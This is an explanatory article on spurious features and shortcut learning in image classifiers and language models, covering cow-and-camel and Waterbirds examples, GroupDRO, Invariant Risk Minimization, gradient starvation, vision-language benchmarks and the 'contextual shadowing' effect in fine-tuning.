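# Spurious features in in-context learning and the contextual shadowing effect

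## Core features, spurious features and learning in context

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the examples a model has seen but does not determine it. A model that relies on such a property scores well only as long as the correlation holds. The problem affects image classifiers and also large language models, which can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Language models can draw an answer either from the text they are processing or from their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) reported in *New News* that when a piece of news appears in the text during training, a model largely fails to store that news in its weights. They named this the contextual shadowing effect. It differs from being misled by a cue in a prompt, though the two are easy to confuse.

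### Cows, camels and the ground they stand on

A feature is any property computable from an input. In a photograph of an animal, the shape of the body and the colour of the ground are both features. A core feature determines the right answer and continues to do so in new conditions. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines it as a feature that has the same value for two inputs if and only if they have the same label. A spurious feature only tends to occur with the label, so the association can fail. A shortcut is a rule that gets answers right by using a spurious feature. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people train a model and those in which they use it.

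Suppose a training set holds 50 photographs of cows and 50 of camels, with most of the cows on grass and most of the camels on sand. This is a simplified version of a real problem with photographs of cows on beaches. The table shows the results of applying the shortcut "grass means cow, sand means camel" to this set and to a new set in which each animal appears equally often on grass and sand.

| Group | Training photographs | The shortcut's answer | Right | Balanced photographs | Right |
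|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 45 | cow | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| Cows on sand | 5 | camel | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Camels on sand | 45 | camel | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| Camels on grass | 5 | cow | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 90 | 100 | 50 |

The shortcut scores 90% on the training set, with 100% on the two large groups (the majority groups) and 0% on the two small ones (the minority groups). The same rule would score 50% on photographs with balanced backgrounds and 10% on photographs that reversed the training proportions. A rule based on body shape would score 100% on all three. Testing the model only on photographs gathered in the same way as the training set would give 90% accuracy without revealing the failure on the minority groups. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst, which is 0%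 for the shortcut.

The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces most such correlations to the way people select data. Some datasets over-represent certain groups, as in the table. Others contain too little information to distinguish between explanations. If all 50 cows had stood on grass and all 50 camels on sand, the shape rule and the ground rule would both have scored 100% in training, and the data would have given no reason to prefer shape over ground.

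Researchers have not settled on one definition of a shortcut. Li and colleagues list three: a feature that works on familiar data but fails under distribution shift, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that tiny, deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. The colour of the ground meets the first two definitions. *DDB* (2025) applies the causal definition to CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use to train classifiers to recognise blond hair. Hair colour is the core feature, but most of the blond people in CelebA are women with long hair, so gender and hair length are spurious features that a classifier can use instead.

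A model may rely on a feature that is right 90% of the time, even when another is always right, if the less reliable one is easier to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. They describe a shortcut feature as more available but less predictive than the alternative. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed a simple example. Each input is a list of 300 numbers, and each label is +1 or −1. One number always equals the label. Another agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples, and they multiplied it by ten to make it easier to extract. The remaining 298 are random noise.

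A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples classified all of them correctly, but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its test accuracy was about 90% where the spurious feature pointed to the right label and about 30% elsewhere. It had fitted the training examples where the spurious feature pointed to the wrong label by memorising their noise. The result shows that a model can still rely on a spurious feature when a perfect core feature is present. It does not show that models always take the easier cue, because the factor of ten matters: the accompanying proof requires the spurious feature to be large relative to the noise.

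### Answers in the prompt and answers in the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", after which "jumps" should have the highest probability among some 32,000 tokens. To write a longer passage, the model adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation. Many tasks need only one such prediction. For example, to classify a sentence as favourable or unfavourable, one can add "The sentiment of this sentence is" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of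 examples, commonly uses the same objective of predicting the next token.

In-context learning means picking up a task or a fact from the text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that contains "hello->bonjour" and "thank you->merci", followed by "goodbye->" with the answer left blank. The two complete pairs are demonstrations, from which a model can infer that it should supply the French word. The model holds what it learns this way in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing the text, so it loses the gain when the demonstrations are removed. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, these activations are vectors that the model keeps for predicting later tokens (*Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot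 Learning*, 2026).

In-weights learning stores a task or fact in the model's weights during training, so the model can use it without seeing it in the prompt. One model can learn both in context and in weights. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, on eight questions about where people live, half of them with invented names of people and cities. One question was where Kaitlyn lives, and the answer was Kingston. The question contains no clue to the city, so the model could answer correctly only by storing the pair. It did so for all the real names and about half of the invented ones.

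They then put a contradictory statement before the question, saying that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, an imaginary city. Before fine-tuning, the model always answered Kjheergg. The fine-tuned model sometimes answered with the stored city instead, and even when it did not, the stored answer was more probable than before fine-tuning. The experiment had only eight questions, but it shows that stored knowledge and context can compete to determine the answer.

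### Why an easy prediction teaches little

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for a single prediction is

loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. If p is 1, the loss is zero. With natural logarithms it is about 0.02 when p is 0.98 and about 3.9 when p is 0.02.

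How far a training step moves the weights depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each quantity in the model changes. For the logit of any token, the gradient is

gradient = p − y

where p is now that token's own probability, and y is 1 for the right token and 0 for every other. The derivation takes two lines. Softmax makes the probability of a token equal to the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of such exponentials over the whole vocabulary, so −log p for the right token equals minus its logit plus the logarithm of that sum. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to a token's logit gives back the token's probability, and the other term contributes −1 for the right token and nothing for the rest.

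If the right token has a probability of 0.02, the gradient on its logit is −0.98, and the training step pushes that logit up strongly. At a probability of 0.98, the gradient is −0.02, which is 49 times smaller. The step also pushes each wrong token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability, as *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) notes for fine-tuning, so these pushes shrink too as the right token becomes more probable. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) shows that the gradient on the internal vector from which the model computes its logits is p − y multiplied by the output weights. Earlier layers receive this gradient through further multiplications, so they get little signal when every p is close to its y.

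An example that the model already predicts well therefore changes the weights only slightly. This is true whether the model relied on the cow's body or on the grass, because the formula contains only the probabilities and the right answer.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how a network that learns one feature faster than the others may fail to learn the rest, because the examples that this feature already handles contribute less and less gradient. In a demonstration with points in a plane, a slight shift of the data made the two classes separable along the horizontal axis alone. The network then reached a negligible loss and ignored the vertical direction, which it had used before the shift.

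*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows how the same arithmetic can leave a model relying on the ground beneath the animal. We can reduce each photograph to two numbers of equal size, one for shape and one for ground. At the start of training the loss is about the same on every example, so the first steps strengthen each feature according to how much more often it agrees with the label than disagrees. This difference is 1 for shape and, with the proportions in the table, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for ground. Later steps could undo the reliance on ground, but by then the model fits the examples and the gradients have decayed, so the correction takes exponentially long.

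With unlimited training, a linear model would end up ignoring the ground in this tiny dataset, so it relies on the ground only because training stops at a practical time. To check that the same mechanism operates in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built an image set in which the spurious feature agreed with the label exactly half the time, then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the resulting set relied more on the spurious feature, even though the duplicates added no new pictures. They also identified a second mechanism that does not depend on when training stops. On realistic data, classifying the majority of examples by background and fitting the few exceptions separately can take smaller weights than classifying every example by shape.

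### An easy cue at prompt time and at training time

A language model can meet an easy cue when someone uses it or when someone trains it, and the consequences differ.

When a model learns in context, the spurious cue is in the prompt's demonstrations. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a prompt in which the sentences that mention flowers are all labelled "positive". A model may take the mention of flowers as the rule and mislabel a complaint about flowers. They call this an acquired shortcut and distinguish it from instinctive shortcuts, which are preferences a model brings from training, such as favouring an answer option because of its place in the list. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained to classify images from examples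 in their context are also susceptible to spurious features. Following an acquired shortcut does not change the model's weights, and a prompt with better demonstrations can remove the error.

During training, an easy cue in the context can keep a model from learning information in its weights. Suppose, in a version that Chan and colleagues did not run, that each training example stated that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston and then asked where she lives, with the loss computed on the answer. The model could copy "Kingston" from the statement. If that raised the probability of the answer from 0.02 to 0.98, the learning signal on it would fall to one forty-ninth of its size, and training would do little to store the city in the weights. The model might then fail to name the city when asked without the statement.

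Park and colleagues interpret their results this way, saying that the answer carries no learning signal because it is "no surprise given news in context". Lampinen and colleagues provide the link to in-context learning, which they define broadly to include any case where earlier text lowers the loss on later predictions. A model does this in training as readily as in use, and each time it does, it can learn less from the later text.

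This outcome depends on how training assigns the loss. Chan and colleagues also analysed an idealised learner with an in-weights predictor, an in-context predictor and a gate that learns to favour whichever has had the lower loss. Their algorithm gives each predictor its own loss, so the in-weights predictor keeps improving even on examples where the context already determines the answer. An ordinary language model has a single loss on its final output, so a helpful context removes most of the training signal for all the components that produce that output.

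Contextual shadowing refers only to the training-time effect, in which a model fails to store information in its weights because that information is in the context during fine-tuning. The information need not be spurious. In the Kaitlyn example, the statement is true and determines the answer, and the failure appears when the statement is later missing. A shadowed model has stored too little, unlike a cow classifier that relies on grass, which has stored a bad rule. Shadowing also differs from context reliance, in which a model has stored a fact but recalls it only when the text that surrounded it in training is present. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) attributes context reliance to gradient descent as well, which in its analysis ties a new fact to the whole surrounding passage instead of to the words that matter.

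## The cow on the beach

The example of software failing to recognise a cow away from grass began with three photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows each with the five labels in which Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service, was most confident. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99, followed by "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, the labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third photograph, also from a beach, got "no person", "mammal", "water", "beach" and "two".

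The figure is an illustrative example. It shows only five labels for each photograph, so "cow" may have ranked sixth. Comparing three different photographs also cannot isolate the effect of the ground. The paper's experiment used other animals and pictures.

### Familiar and new camera locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when it detects heat or movement. Its background changes little between images, and no photographer chooses the shot. Beery and colleagues took 57,868 images from 20 camera-trap locations in the American Southwest, each labelled with one of 15 classes of animal or as empty. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images from the same locations on other days and from nine new locations. They used images from the remaining location to decide when to stop training. They ran the experiment once with whole images and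 once with images cropped to a box around the animal. The table gives the share of animals that the classifier got wrong.

| Input | Familiar locations | New locations | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 points | 2.15 |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 points | 2.40 |

Cropping out most of the background roughly halved the difference in percentage points between the error rates at new and familiar locations, but the classifier still made 2.4 times as many errors at new locations. The backgrounds it had learned therefore don't fully explain its failures there. They may not account for all of the improvement either, because cropping also enlarges the animal within the small square image that the network receives, which would help at any location.

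Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between locations, and a box around an animal still contains some background. The classifier once mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Using all the images from each training location instead of a quarter of them improved accuracy at new locations by less than three points, so more pictures from the same places would not have closed the gap. Finding an animal transferred better to new locations than identifying its species. A detector scored about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones on mean average precision, a measure that penalises both missed animals and false detections.

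Camera-trap researchers often state the result more strongly. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, write that such a model learns to associate species with the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of particular stations instead of with the animals. The cropping result supports only part of that claim. Fergus and colleagues also cite later work in which a model trained in the United States reached 81.8% accuracy on Canadian images of the same species, and one in Gabon reached 90% at 227 independent camera stations. Their own detector for British mammals has a mean average precision of 98.4%, but they tested it on images from the sites that supplied its training data and left testing at new sites to future work.

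### How the camels joined the cow

A year later, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) added camels to the example. It cites Beery and colleagues and describes a network that has learned to tell cows from camels by the landscape and therefore fails on cows on sandy beaches. Arjovsky and colleagues presented this as a thought experiment and did not train such a network. The familiar example thus combines real photographs, mislabelled by a service whose inner workings are unknown, with an imaginary classifier whose shortcut is known because they chose it.

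Other papers soon reused the example of the two animals. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) opens with it, and *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turned it into a synthetic test problem in which some numbers represent the animal and others the background. The background numbers are a hundred times larger, which gives the background the advantage in availability that Hermann and colleagues describe.

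Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a training method that uses differences between datasets to identify the spurious feature. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. If camels stand on sand equally often and both animals are equally common, an animal on grass is a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. The best way to use the ground therefore differs between the two, while the best way to use body shape is the same. Ordinary training pools the pictures and loses this clue. Invariant Risk Minimization keeps them apart as separate "environments" and looks for a representation of the data on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. In its practical form, it minimises

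sum over environments of (error + λ × penalty)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is the squared gradient of that environment's error with respect to a multiplier on the model's output, taken where the multiplier equals 1. It is zero when a small rescaling of the output would not improve the predictions in that environment.

They tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits, with the task of telling low digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that recognised every digit could score only 75% from the digits alone. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. An ordinarily trained model scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A model trained with Invariant Risk Minimization scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% test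 score of a model trained on grey images. Unlike the ground in the cow and camel table, colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did, so relying on it raised training accuracy.

The method needs data sorted into environments where the spurious correlation differs in strength. If grass appeared with cows equally often in every environment, the method could not identify it as spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues proved their guarantee only for linear models, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that a predictor can be invariant across whole populations but may not appear invariant in finite samples.

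### Shortcuts in vision-language models

The classifiers in these studies learned one task from one labelled dataset. A vision-language model learns from a vast collection of images and text and can answer questions about any picture, so nobody can list the correlations in its training data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead started from a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected the 11,225 it got wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a spurious feature, such as an umbrella that leads a model to call a sunny day rainy. For each of these errors, the researchers generated pictures with and without the suspected feature. They kept a case only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

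This left 124 spurious patterns, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones. On the original images, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On the synthetic images, the best score was 51.5%, while on ordinary questions from the same sources the models scored between 64% and 85%. These figures do not measure how often models fail in general, because Yang and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. But other companies' models also scored below chance, which suggests that the same cues led them to the same wrong answers.

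Asking a model to reason step by step helped little, but warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its score on the original images from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on synthetic images for some of the patterns and tested it on patterns it had not seen. Its accuracy on the original images rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Adding ordinary questions to the training set made both the gain and the loss smaller, with accuracy of 64.8% on the original images and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

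Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to attend to the whole scene, and that shortcuts may account for some of models' ordinary accuracy. But the conspicuous cue in the synthetic training questions pointed to a wrong option, so the model could also have improved by learning to avoid the answer the cue suggested. That rule would transfer to new spurious patterns and would reduce accuracy on ordinary images, where the obvious answer is usually right.

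### Tests from 2026

Newer models have replaced those in SpuriVerse, but tests published in 2026 still find that models rely on context. The closest successor to the cow photographs is CounterAnimal, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes. It contains real photographs of 45 kinds of animal, grouped by whether the background is common or uncommon for that animal. CLIP models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions, do significantly worse on uncommon backgrounds, such as grass behind a polar bear.

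In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the other objects in a picture. They calculated which kinds of object appear together more often than expected by chance, then compared photographs of an object alongside typical objects (a dog with a frisbee) and atypical ones (a dog with a spoon). Across five families of image model, scores were 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower when the other objects were atypical. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more training data did not reduce it.

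Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, found a different pattern in 194 CLIP-type models. One test used images of city and country cars pasted onto city and country scenes beside a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Worst-group accuracy on this test had almost no correlation with model size (0.05) and a moderate correlation with the amount of training data (0.41). Careful data selection also mattered, with models trained on one curated collection averaging 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two studies' findings on data differ, perhaps because one measures a gap between conditions and the other measures accuracy in the worst condition. Neither gives reason to expect that increasing model size alone will solve the problem.

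General-purpose models can show larger drops. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 and three other models whether particular objects were present in a set of photographs. When the questions fitted the scene, the models scored between 96 and 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and imagined objects. They scored about 60 on the same photographs when the questions were about present objects that did not suit the scene or absent objects that did. For example, GPT-5 missed a train in an office. The comparison used only 50 questions of each kind, and an out-of-place object may also be smaller or harder to see.

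In other tests, the misleading cue is the object's identity. *CounterCount* (2026) compares images that show the usual number of some feature with images that show an unusual number. The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the usual images and 49.5% on the unusual ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the usual images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the unusual ones. In the counting part of *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the expected but wrong answer for 84.5% of the altered images.

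Ordinary tests can hide this behaviour. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, replaced ordinary pictures with visual noise and found that models still answered more than 95% of a set of commonsense questions correctly. They also built a benchmark of pictures that defy expectations, in which a model got credit for an image only if it answered all six questions about it correctly. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60%, against 96% for people. Objects in the wrong setting were among the easier cases for most models, and objects in an impossible state, such as burning ice, were the hardest. The cow on the beach may therefore no longer be the hardest kind of exception.

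A model that gives the expected answer for an altered picture may have missed the contradicting evidence, or it may have registered it without using it. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) supports the second explanation for coarse features. Images reconstructed from the final layers of three models matched the altered picture more closely than the natural one, so those layers still contained the contradicting evidence.

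Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested the same question with demonstrations. Asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock, a model answered two. After it was shown examples of other animals with the correct counts, it answered three. Across five tasks, 16 demonstrations raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, by 27.2 percentage points on images that contradicted expectations and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The weights did not change, so the model must already have had much of the necessary ability. Smaller models gained less, and the largest model lost 6.3 points on ordinary images in the counting task. Where possible, Wang and colleagues balanced the answers in the demonstrations and mixed ordinary with altered images. A prompt containing only ordinary images would have given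 the model no evidence that the expected answer could be wrong.

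## Waterbirds in trained classifiers and in-context learners

Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs that researchers use to measure how much an image classifier relies on backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. This makes the background's effect easier to isolate than in camera-trap pictures, where the lighting and viewing angle change along with the background.

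In the Waterbirds dataset, seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show forests. The training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of them right, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%, as with the grass rule for cows. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so there are enough exceptions to measure accuracy reliably for every group.

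### Ordinary training and GroupDRO

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all training images. With standard settings, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The average is still high because it weights each group by its share of the training set, so misclassifying every waterbird on land would lower it by only 1.2 percentage points.

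Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.05 on the two large groups, 1.0 on landbirds on water and 2.0 on waterbirds on land, while another has a loss of 0.2 on every group. The first model is better under ordinary training because its average loss over the training set is lower, at 0.11. The second is better under GroupDRO because its highest group loss is 0.2, compared with 2.0 for the first.

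The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. For each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by the exponential of a small step size times the loss, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. With a step size of 0.1, a loss of 2.0 raises a group's weight by 22% before rescaling, while a loss of 0.05 raises it by 0.5%. The algorithm then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses have more influence.

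GroupDRO alone is not enough for a large network, because a network that has memorised the training set has almost no loss in any group, which leaves little to correct. With standard settings, GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, it scored 41.1%, the same as ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the networks from memorising every image. Ordinary training then did even worse on the exceptions, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% on training images and 21.3% on test images. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on test images was 84.6%. It rose to 90.5% when they adjusted each group's loss by adding a constant divided by the square root of the group's size. With a constant of 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03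 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

The table shows results on Waterbirds after a wider search for the best settings. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training that draws from all four groups equally often.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| GroupDRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Equal sampling gives most of the gain here, but it is less reliable elsewhere. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are spuriously associated with contradiction, equal sampling had a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for GroupDRO.

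GroupDRO requires someone to identify the spurious feature and label it in every training image, although the labels can be imperfect. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same weight penalty.

### Why the background outweighs the bird

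The bird predicts the label even better than the background does, so the background's correlation with the label does not fully explain these failures. Hermann and colleagues tested this on their own version of Waterbirds, in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive in training, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Accuracy on those images rose when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

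Trained classifiers appear to rely on the background partly because it usually covers more of the photograph than the bird does. In a simpler test, Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that, by the paper's measure, a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label increased. This complicates the distinction between how available a feature is and how well it predicts the label. The paper also identifies class imbalance as a second shortcut in Waterbirds, since always answering "landbird" would be right for 77% of the training images. Both shortcuts give the wrong answer for a waterbird on land.

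Another explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. They built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. Both halves indicated the label, and a network could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. Networks trained on the combined images still relied entirely on the digit, and randomly swapping the vehicles between images did not change their predictions.

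Shah and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial dataset in which a simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each of several complex features allowed 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. They could have done better, since they reached 100% when the simple feature was absent.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how an easier feature can take over. Let the bird input be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the background input be +3 for water and −3 for land. The factor of three is an arbitrary stand-in for the background's greater availability. The classifier calculates

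score = (bird weight × bird input) + (background weight × background input)

and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. The background agrees with the label in 95% of the images. Both weights start at zero, and training uses the cross-entropy loss with a step size of 0.5.

At the start, the right answer has a probability of 0.5 on every image. The first step therefore raises the bird weight by 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and the background weight by 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.675. The background input has a size of 3, so the background now moves the score by 2.03, compared with 0.25 for the bird. The table shows the calculation over 40 steps.

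| Steps | Effect of bird on score | Effect of background on score | Probability of right answer when they agree | Probability of right answer when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.03 | 91% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.46 | 96% | 15% |
| 40 | 1.70 | 1.91 | 97% | 45% |

After one step, the classifier correctly classifies all the images with the usual background, but it still gets the exceptions wrong after 40 steps. The average gradient on the bird weight falls from 0.5 in the first step to 0.13 in the second, because the classifier already assigns a high probability to the right answer for most images. Without the factor of three, the bird would have a larger effect than the background from the first step onwards (0.25 against 0.225), and the classifier would get the exceptions right.

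*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this loss of learning signal. *Gradient Starvation* formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens in a simplified network with two interacting features of unequal strength. It also describes a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can predict every move by following the arrows, and once it does, training provides no further signal for learning chess.

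A few more training steps would correct the two-input classifier, because it has no other way to fit the exceptions. A large network can memorise them instead, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did. Their proof relies on ordinary training approaching the smallest-weight classifier that separates all the examples by a fixed margin, and on an amplified spurious feature needing only a small weight. With more random numbers in each input, the benefit of memorising the exceptions grows faster than the disturbance to the other examples. Similarly, the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds had perfect accuracy on the training exceptions but did poorly on new ones.

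Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that linear models had little bias towards available features, but that adding a single nonlinear layer produced such a bias. The studies' results probably differ because of the data. In the basic version of Hermann and colleagues' experiment, the inputs varied in only two directions, one for each feature, so a linear model had no random details to memorise.

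Both lines of analysis suggest changing the loss. A classifier that used only the bird could score every image with equal confidence, whereas one that uses the background is more confident when bird and background agree. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that rise again once the score for the right answer passes a threshold. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a similar method that penalises large logits. On CelebA, this penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The method did not need gender labels for the training images, but the researchers had to tune four settings for this task.

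Whether these theories describe the background of a real photograph is less certain. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) points out that existing definitions of simplicity do not establish what makes a feature of a natural image easy or hard to learn. Shah and colleagues could count the straight pieces of a boundary only because they had constructed the features, and they only hypothesized that real spurious features are simple. Hermann and colleagues provide more direct evidence for Waterbirds, since they changed the background and saw the network's accuracy change.

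### Retraining the last layer

A network that misclassifies a waterbird on land may not have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this but given more weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished these possibilities by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background. They trained ResNet-50 on four versions of the data, and the table gives each network's worst-group accuracy.

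| Training images | Test images with land and water | Test images with grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Without a misleading background, all four networks recognised the birds about equally well, including the one that had never seen a bird on the wrong background during training. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a picture were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. As in the two-input classifier, the network had information about the bird, but the background could outweigh it.

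The network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned the link between birds and scenes from Waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on the original test images was only 75.2%. Worst-group accuracy may therefore reflect difficulty with unfamiliar or cluttered scenes as well as reliance on a shortcut.

If a network has already learned features that identify the bird, changing how it combines its features may be enough to reduce its reliance on the background. The last layer of a ResNet-50 is a linear classifier that weights the features from earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only this layer, training the new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of GroupDRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from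 46.9% to 88.3%. The method needs labels for the spurious feature only in the small balanced set.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the vehicles completely. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a digit in the top half of each image and a harder core feature in the bottom half, which was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a new last layer could still recover the core feature unless it was a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the images, a new last layer could recover all three core features. A network can therefore learn a core feature without using it, although it may fail to learn a difficult one if the spurious feature matches the label in every training image.

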